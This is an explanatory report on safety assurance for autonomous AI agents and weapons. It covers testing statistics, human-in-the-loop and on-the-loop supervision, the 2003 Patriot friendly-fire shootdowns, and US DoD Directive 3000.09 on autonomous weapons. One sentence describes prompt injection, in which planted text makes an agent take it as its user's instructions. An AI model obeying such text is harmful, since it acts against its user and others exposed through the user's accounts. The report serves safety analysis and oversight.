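# Safety assurance for autonomous AI agents in defence, human-centred industry and consumer products

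## What safety assurance means for a system that acts on its own

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railway signals and power stations, mostly with methods that assume designers can specify in advance what the machine should do. That assumption is harder to meet for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, through software tools or machinery, without a person directing each step. Whoever approves an agent therefore has to vouch for the safety of actions that nobody specified in advance.

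Armed forces, manufacturers and software companies now use or sell AI systems that act on their own. They work under different laws and worry about different accidents, but each must decide what to check before use, what limits to set on the system's actions, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### What counts as an agent

Definitions vary widely, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) attempts to compare them. According to a summary of it, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed for specific goals, and adapts as inputs change. The summary reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several agents divide up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

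*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of tests instead of a single definition of an agent. Its catalogue of 30 products includes only those that can work mostly without continuous user input, break a high-level goal into steps, change something in their surroundings through tools, and cope with instructions that leave gaps. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help and have permission to write to a computer. The requirement to cope with gaps, labelled generality in the index, suits a catalogue of office and consumer software but would exclude most weapons and factory machines. That is too narrow for safety purposes, because a machine with a single job can still injure someone through an action that no person chose.

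A simple robotic lawnmower is fixed automation. It drives until it meets a buried wire, turns and drives on, and its designer could write its whole behaviour on one page. A more capable mower has a camera and a trained model that recognises grass, flower beds, pets and people, and its owner tells it only to keep the lawn short. This mower is an agent because it decides how to do that: it picks its own route, waits for the rain to stop and avoids the corner where a child is playing. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. Unlike traditional automation, they argue, an agent can put together and carry out new sequences of actions, and can change its tactics as it goes. They describe a loop in which the agent observes, reasons, acts, updates its memory and starts again. Errors can build up from one turn of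 the loop to the next, and some actions cannot be undone.

Writing about software generally, Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly, whereas chatbots often do harm through users who act on what they read. A chatbot's bad advice about lawnmowers, for example, does no harm until someone follows it.

### What an assessor would ask about the mower

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification for a robotic mower requires the blades to stop within two seconds of somebody lifting it, a tester lifts it a few hundred times and measures how long the blades take to stop. Validation means checking that the specified system does what its users need under real conditions. The mower could pass every lifting test and still cut a toddler who crawls up to it, because the toddler doesn't lift it and the people who wrote the specification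 did not consider that case.

Any result holds only for the operating conditions (the environment, tasks and limits) for which engineers designed and tested the system. For the mower, these might be dry grass, daylight, gentle slopes and a fenced garden. Car engineers call much the same thing the "operational design domain". Al-Refai and colleagues cite the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when no component has broken. The standard emphasises defining the domain, detecting when the vehicle has left it, and then falling back to a safe state. A mower designed for daylight follows the same steps if it detects dusk, then stops and parks itself.

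The autonomy boundary sets what a system may do without further human approval, and under which conditions. People easily confuse it with the operating conditions, which describe what the evidence covers. For example, the mower may be able to cut the strip of grass beyond the garden gate, and its maker may have tested it on such strips, but the owner may still want to be asked before it goes there. Problems arise when a system is permitted to act in conditions that the evidence does not cover.

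At the boundary, a person can be involved in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve an action. The mower sends a message to the owner's phone and stays at the gate until the owner answers. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like an owner on the terrace with a stop button. Unlike the first arrangement, this one lets the mower carry on if the owner does nothing. The stop button's protection therefore depends on the owner's attention and reaction time, and the blade can reach someone's foot before the owner presses the button.

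Commercial products mix the two. Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, four browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and five agents offer a "watch mode" for critical actions. Their scale for the user's role has five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer needs a working stop control to be on the loop in any useful sense.

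### Weapons, factories and browsers

In defence, the people at risk include the system's own crew, friendly forces and nearby civilians. Because a weapon is meant to do harm, the failure is harm to the wrong people or at a time no commander chose. The state buys the system, uses it and largely regulates it. Defence ministry officials approve it for service, and commanders authorise its use in an operation. Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. The decision to activate such a weapon may be the last human decision before a strike.

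In manufacturing, the person at risk is usually the worker beside the machine, and the manufacturer and the employer share the duty to keep that worker safe. The European Commission's policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021) describes an approach to production that starts from the worker's needs and has three elements. Human-centric production adapts the technology to the worker rather than the reverse. Sustainable production reuses materials and stays within planetary limits, and resilient production can withstand shocks such as a pandemic. The brief also calls for workers to be closely involved in designing robots and AI, and for a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions.

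The brief reports 3.3 million non-fatal accidents and more than 3,500 deaths at work in the European Union in 2017, and argues that machines could take over many of the dangerous tasks that led to them. That may well be right, but a robot that takes over heavy lifting also brings a moving arm into the worker's space, so someone has to show that the worker is safer overall.

Industry 4.0 began in Germany in 2011 as a programme to modernise factories with connected sensors, data and software. The European Commission regards it as a mainly techno-economic vision and presents Industry 5.0 as an extension of it rather than the next stage. On this account, a production line that meets its output target while wearing out its staff fails by the standard of Industry 5.0, even though it succeeds by that of Industry 4.0.

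German industry bodies reject both the account and the label. *The fourth industrial revolution and "Industry 5.0"*, a joint statement by the Research Council Industrie 4.0 and Platform Industrie 4.0 from April 2024, calls the new term "neither necessary nor helpful" and maintains that Industry 4.0 aimed to benefit workers and society from the start. Both bodies have an interest in defending the Industry 4.0 name, but Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, partly supports them. He finds that the German debate covered work design from the outset, with the metalworkers' union taking part. He describes Industry 5.0 as a top-down initiative with broad, unspecific goals and little company participation so far, and he expects both ideas to lose political weight as manufacturers struggle with costs. A critic quoted in Computer Weekly sees no real technological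 advance behind the term.

The criticism is valid, because the instruments listed on the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page are those of a policy programme: an award, a community of practice with more than 350 members, and a prototype self-assessment tool that the community saw in March 2026. The Commission's definition contains no technical test that a robot could pass or fail. It is useful for safety assurance in a more modest way, because it identifies the person whose interests the evidence has to cover.

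Consumer agent platforms are products that let members of the public give an AI agent access to their browser, files, accounts or computer. Staufer and colleagues catalogue browser agents that click, type and navigate on web pages, and command-line agents that edit files and execute commands. Makers advertise them for filling in forms, ordering and booking. An agent working inside a logged-in browser can in principle do whatever the account holder can do there, which also exposes other people, such as those whose messages are in the mailbox. Usually the developer decides when to release the product and the user decides what to connect to it, and no official approves either step in advance. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

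### Why learned behaviour strains the older methods

Engineers trained the mower's camera system to distinguish a child from a shrub, rather than writing the rule themselves. They collected labelled pictures and ran a procedure that adjusted a very large number of numerical settings until the system's answers were mostly right. The rule is contained in those settings, but no person can read it from them.

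This makes verification awkward from the start, because verification needs a specification. A tester can check "the blades stop within two seconds of lifting", but "stop for children" leaves open which images count as a child, such as one in a raincoat, under a blanket or half behind a tree. If engineers could list all the cases, they would hardly need to train a model. Goals are even harder to specify for agents that work in language. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, give "escalate appropriately" and "use tools safely" as typical goals, and point out that such goals are partial and depend on context and on what happened earlier in the task. They also note that an agent can take different paths from the same starting state. Repeating a test may therefore give a different result, so the tester has to specify how much variation is acceptable.

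Unfamiliar inputs are another hazard. A trained model returns an answer even for a picture unlike any in its training data, often with no sign of a problem. The first snow of the year or a low sun may be enough to cause this. Al-Refai and colleagues add missing information, failed tools and deliberate manipulation to the list of hazards. On a consumer platform, manipulation can be as simple as prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as instructions from its user. The fallback that ISO 21448 encourages depends on detecting that conditions have changed. In a camera system, the detector may itself have to be a trained model with the same weakness.

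An update that retrains the mower to stop for hedgehogs can also change how it behaves around children, because the same settings serve both. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), it is likely to be infeasible to use data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component to support a reliability claim for a new one, since nobody can explain what changed inside. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites newer statistical methods that do reuse earlier evidence, but they assume that the change is an improvement. An opaque model also makes it hard for an assessor to find grounds for that assumption.

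The makers of many consumer and office agents don't control when their agents change. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a change by one of three suppliers can alter an agent even when its developer has changed nothing. Researchers have paid little attention to evidence that goes out of date. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and 14 with validity over time. One reviewer screened the papers and nobody graded their quality, so these figures measure how much attention each topic received rather than how much progress researchers made.

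### What testing alone can show

One way to assess an autonomous system's safety is to run it and count the accidents, without examining its internal workings. This works for modest safety claims, but strong ones require a discouragingly large amount of testing.

Treat each hour of operation as one trial, and let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in any given hour. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

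(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours requires the bound 3/n to fall to one in a million, so n must be about three million failure-free hours. One mower running day and night would need about 342 years, but a thousand mowers would need about four months if they all ran the same software throughout.

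A mower that meets the safety target can still fail the test. If its true rate were exactly one failure per million hours, it would pass the three-million-hour test only one time in twenty. A mower ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. One failure during the test raises the required test time to roughly 4.7 million hours, or more than 540 years on one machine.

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because it would require far too much testing. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". Autonomous cars revived the question, and *Assessing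 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses them as its example of how hard it is to gain confidence in very low failure rates.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant, the test conditions match the conditions of use, and somebody notices every failure. Salako and Muhammad, who treat each decision of a car's safety monitor as one trial, concede that independence is "only approximate, at best". Hours of use are not fully independent either, since an hour on a wet lawn tends to follow another hour on the same lawn. To keep conditions stable, Salako and Muhammad count only the decisions within a fixed slice of driving, for instance dry daytime city traffic in one speed band with one software version. Narrowing the slice improves the statistics but makes them apply to less of the driving.

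Counting failures also takes judgement. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish false alarms, such as a mower stopping for a leaf, from missed dangers, such as a mower failing to stop for a foot. They show that assessors who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

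In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied how links between trials affect confidence in a system. In some scenarios, a run with no failures justified less confidence than a run with a few, plausibly because an unbroken string of successes can mean the tests kept repeating one another. They also found that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before operational testing begins. Below that level, testing is futile, and good results eventually lower confidence in the system.

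*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that an assessor who already has fairly high confidence in a car could reduce the road testing to a feasible amount. Engineers have to get that prior confidence from how they build the system and from the reasons they can give for trusting the design, since running the system longer can't provide it.

In one common design, which Salako and Muhammad describe for a car, a complex learned channel proposes an action, a checker examines it, and a selector either passes it on or switches to a minimal-risk fallback. In principle, this greatly reduces the testing needed. If the mower's camera system makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand hours, and a separate bumper switch misses one such mistake in a thousand, together they let through about one per million hours. Testers could check each component's figure with about three thousand failure-free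 trials, using dummies on a test lawn for the switch.

The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that, for separately programmed versions of the same software, engineers could neither assume independent failure nor prove it by experiment at the levels required. Physical parts can also fail together, since tall wet grass might blind the camera and jam the bumper at the same time. A checker that works on a different physical principle, and is simple enough for engineers to verify completely, gives a better reason to expect independence. Run-time assurance is based on this idea and uses a simple, verified monitor to override a complex controller before the system leaves a set of safe states. The same idea underlies the performance levels with which machine builders grade the reliability of a safety function such as an emergency stop. Someone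 else must still be able to examine the argument for independence, and a safety case sets it out for them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

Reliability figures still have some value. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* allows that it may be possible to test a whole system enough if it has automated tests or a trustworthy simulation. Software agents seem like candidates, since a developer can run a thousand copies overnight.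 But copies of one model share the same flaws, and if they all work through the same few tasks on the same test websites, the runs amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

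## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Army has fielded it since 1984, with Raytheon as the main contractor. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Most of the problems came from how people supervised a system that was usually right. Engineers had programmed its rules explicitly, so none of the problems came from a trained model that people couldn't interpret.

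A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object and its computer classifies it, partly by how it flies. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step.

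In 2003, Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Shortly before midnight GMT, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. Their equipment sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the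 Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

The query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had tested the IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

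The Board also criticised the classification criteria as too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so a fighter descending to land could match them. The Board wanted criteria based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. It also found that the crew was working almost alone. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

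It is unclear from published accounts whether the Patriot batteries were in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to fire and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley implies that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the general operating protocol "largely automatic". The crew could have stopped the launch in either mode.

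American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a narrower conclusion from US Central Command's own investigation, which blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder, found no negligence by the crew and led to no discipline.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, this let the computer stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave people a chance to check each target again, but it also meant that readying a launcher, ordinarily a preparatory step, became the decision to fire.

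On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, where two US Navy F/A-18s were heading back to their carrier. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the false missile track to radar interference. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, homed in on one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that, in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

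The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account, from a Central Command summary. In that account, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery made it too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

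The accounts disagree about whether the radars misidentified a real aircraft or showed a missile that did not exist, and about whether the command centre meant to fire. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". That would explain how a real aircraft led to a ghost track, but it does not settle whether the command centre meant to fire.

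Press reports suggested that false tracks were common. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the upgraded system had contributed to White's death. The Register (2004) published an account of a Raytheon technician bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" These stories are plausible, but they don't establish what went wrong on 2 April.

### Why the power to veto was not enough

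In both incidents, somebody had the formal power to prevent the deaths. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire. In the other incident, the tactical director could have left the launchers on standby. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided that no discipline was warranted.

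A veto is of little use to an operator who has no reason to doubt the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied mainly on a symbol from the computer they were supposed to be checking, and their weak link to headquarters gave them little to compare it with. In the F/A-18 case, according to Central Command, people at three posts all made the same error and treated one another's reports as separate confirmation. Human supervisors can fail together with the machine or with one another, as other parts of a system can.

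Training also encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The British Board found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The Board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, while Hawley considers Patriot training of the time too short and too reliant on rote drills. Both views can be right, because the crew had met an Army standard that put little weight on recognising a false alarm.

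Hawley adds that operators who mostly supervise lose skill because they get little practice at controlling an engagement, so they notice trouble later and respond more slowly. An Army general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that crews cannot be relied on to stay alert in those conditions. He also reports that the Army reduced crew experience and training after 1991. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

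Hawley has a personal stake in this account. He says he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, but he published it only in 2005, after the shootdowns. However, the British Board and the Defense Science Board independently reported that crews were taught to trust the software.

*Machine Failing* argues that better operators would probably not have made much difference, because even experienced ones would have had very little time or information to justify overruling the computer. This is only partly persuasive, because the British Board found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited. But they would have had to risk their own lives on the symbol being wrong, which is a lot to ask of people with one minute to decide.

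### Was it mainly the identification equipment?

A simpler explanation is that the IFF and the communications failed, and that the crews acted as anyone would have with bad information. The evidence is strong in the Tornado case. The British Board concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board put poor IFF performance first among the three shortfalls it identified, and poor data sharing between air-defence systems second. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF, since the same problem had appeared in many training exercises.

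The explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown much less well. According to Central Command, the posts were in contact, and that contact spread the mistake. If Hawley is right about the false track, the missile did not exist, so there was no transponder signal that could have identified it.

The number of friendly flights also matters. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot fire units during the 30 days of the campaign, with only nine ballistic missiles to engage. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. If, for illustration, the computer had recognised every real missile and mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms alongside nine true ones. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about half the time, even though the computer classified 99.975% of friendly flights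 correctly.

The real record looks excellent per sortie but alarming per engagement. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, and the rate per engagement matters to a crew deciding whether to believe the screen.

Better IFF would have reduced the false alarms and was clearly worth having. But it would not have corrected the third shortfall the Defense Science Board named, which was that Patriot's displays, software and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, while almost everything in the Iraqi sky was friendly. The Army was relying on the automatic mode outside the operating conditions that justified it.

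*Machine Failing* traces the problem to procurement. The Army and Raytheon left most feedback from operators until the design was nearly finished, when changes were slow and expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. This may be the most damaging finding for anyone who relies on testing, because the tests found the fault but the people who approved the system for use could accept the result without having to act on it.

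### What changed afterwards

The British Board asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and for planners and operations staff to work more closely on the use of airspace. The reviewing commander also called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for any IFF failure, and a review of doctrine to improve liaison within the coalition's air operations centre. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way.

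After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. The restriction prevents a lone battery from repeating the mistake of the crew that shot down the Tornado, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives. The US Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. It did not lengthen training substantially, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

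The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but nobody wanted to abandon automation, because a crew that checks each missile in a large salvo may be overwhelmed. For this reason, US policy exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

### Friendly fire since 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One shot down a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy investigation found that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and data link had been failing for weeks,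 but the people on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.

The captain decided to shoot, so this was a failure with a human in the loop. The investigators judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but accepted that faulty equipment and poor support from his team had left him with little grasp of the situation. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that after an airman radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch went almost five minutes without ordering a ceasefire.

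The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and omits the equipment faults. But Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting its air-defence software. Crews were again trusting IFF without knowing whether it worked, two decades after the Defense Science Board complained about it.

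A larger loss in March 2026 is harder to interpret. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) quotes Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake. Early speculation blamed Kuwait's Patriots, according to Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*. The Wall Street Journal then cited unnamed sources who said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on all three. Central Command declined to comment. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, cited US Congressional Research Service figures that list the aircraft as friendly-fire losses. If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case offers little evidence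 about automated ground defences.

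## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains the main US rules for weapons that can pick their own targets. The Department of Defense (2012) first issued it nine years after the Patriot shootdowns and made only administrative changes in 2017. The first major update came in January 2023, according to the introduction to a commentary by Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive.

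Breaking Defense (2023) reported that that update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a new working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Garamone (2023), writing for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, said that the core of the policy was unchanged.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including those that cause more harm to bystanders than the law of war or the commander's intent allows. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

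### How the directive classifies weapons

A weapon's category depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its own targets once an operator has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

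Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these categories to more familiar terms. A semi-autonomous weapon is roughly one with a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised weapon has a human on the loop. An unsupervised autonomous weapon has neither.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that an operator decides what it attacks. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. This classification depends on the crew's actions because the missile can't distinguish a selected target from a similar one.

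A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the definition does not make clear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

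The same hardware can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to attack, so the drone is in practice semi-autonomous. The directive partly covers such cases by requiring weapons with both modes to be approved as autonomous weapons, and by barring commanders from using or modifying a weapon in ways that go beyond its approval. However, the stricter review applies only if someone intends the weapon to work autonomously. A built-in capability that nobody plans to use doesn't trigger it, even if a change of settings would activate that capability.

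### What designers have to build in

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is an autonomy boundary like the lawnmower's at the garden gate, except that the weapon also has the option of ending the engagement.

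The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. They must show the system's state and make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. That last requirement addresses the confusion over launchers that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 shootdown.

Operators also need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. However, the directive does not require a permanent radio link to every weapon, and an enemy may jam any link that exists. When a drone is out of contact, the limits on time and area serve as a substitute for a stop button. They work without anyone's attention but restrict only where and when a mistake can happen, so a drone could still strike a school bus within the permitted area and time.

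Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack. They must use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, which is a demanding standard for a trained model.

### A new weapon's route to approval

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over an area ten kilometres square for up to 40 minutes, uses a camera and a trained model to look for mobile air-defence radars, and dives into any it recognises. An operator chooses the area and launches the drone, but does not choose which vehicle it attacks. Because the operator has specified only a type of target, and not a specific group of targets, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The idea is fairly old. Just Security regards Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, as arguably autonomous by the same definition.

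The drone needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at a procurement decision called Milestone B. For the rest, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the early technology phase. The two approval reviews cover similar topics, but the first is based mostly on designs and plans and the second on results.

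| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, training and procedures |
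| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections in place, plus monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Adequate plans | Results from realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, the officials also check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". For the radar-hunting drone, these would include civilian lorries of similar shape. The legal reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

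Testing comes mainly between the two reviews. Section 3 of the directive calls for verification and validation of hardware and software, repeated cyber testing, and realistic trials during development and in operational conditions. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that any AI is robust. For the drone, verification would include checking that it turns back at the edge of its area, and validation would involve flying it against decoys, camouflage, smoke and jamming, because under the directive the weapon should work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees testing across the services, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and any others designated for oversight.

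The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, though it lists them among the research priorities that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees. It calls for the risk of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. This is sensible for a weapon, but it leaves the assessor without a target figure. By the calculation used earlier for the lawnmower, showing with 95% confidence that the drone chooses wrongly less than once in a thousand attacks would take about 3,000 trial attacks without an error. Nobody is likely to stage that many live trials for one model of drone, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, and the officials would have to judge whether the simulation resembles a battlefield.

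### What happens after a change

After the drone has passed its initial operational tests, any change needs new verification, validation and testing to show that critical safety features have not got worse. A new operating state, such as a mode in which two drones share a target list, needs its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require testers to repeat the operational tests of the whole system.

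A weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding missile launchers to the drone's targets would probably require one. Retraining its model on better pictures of the same radars is harder to classify, because the drone's assigned job stays the same but its behaviour may change in other situations, as with the mower retrained to stop for hedgehogs.

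The directive does not define "substantially", and the service or agency must ask before the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wanted more clarity about who decides whether a review is necessary. That complaint seems fair, because the service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether its own change is big enough to require a new review.

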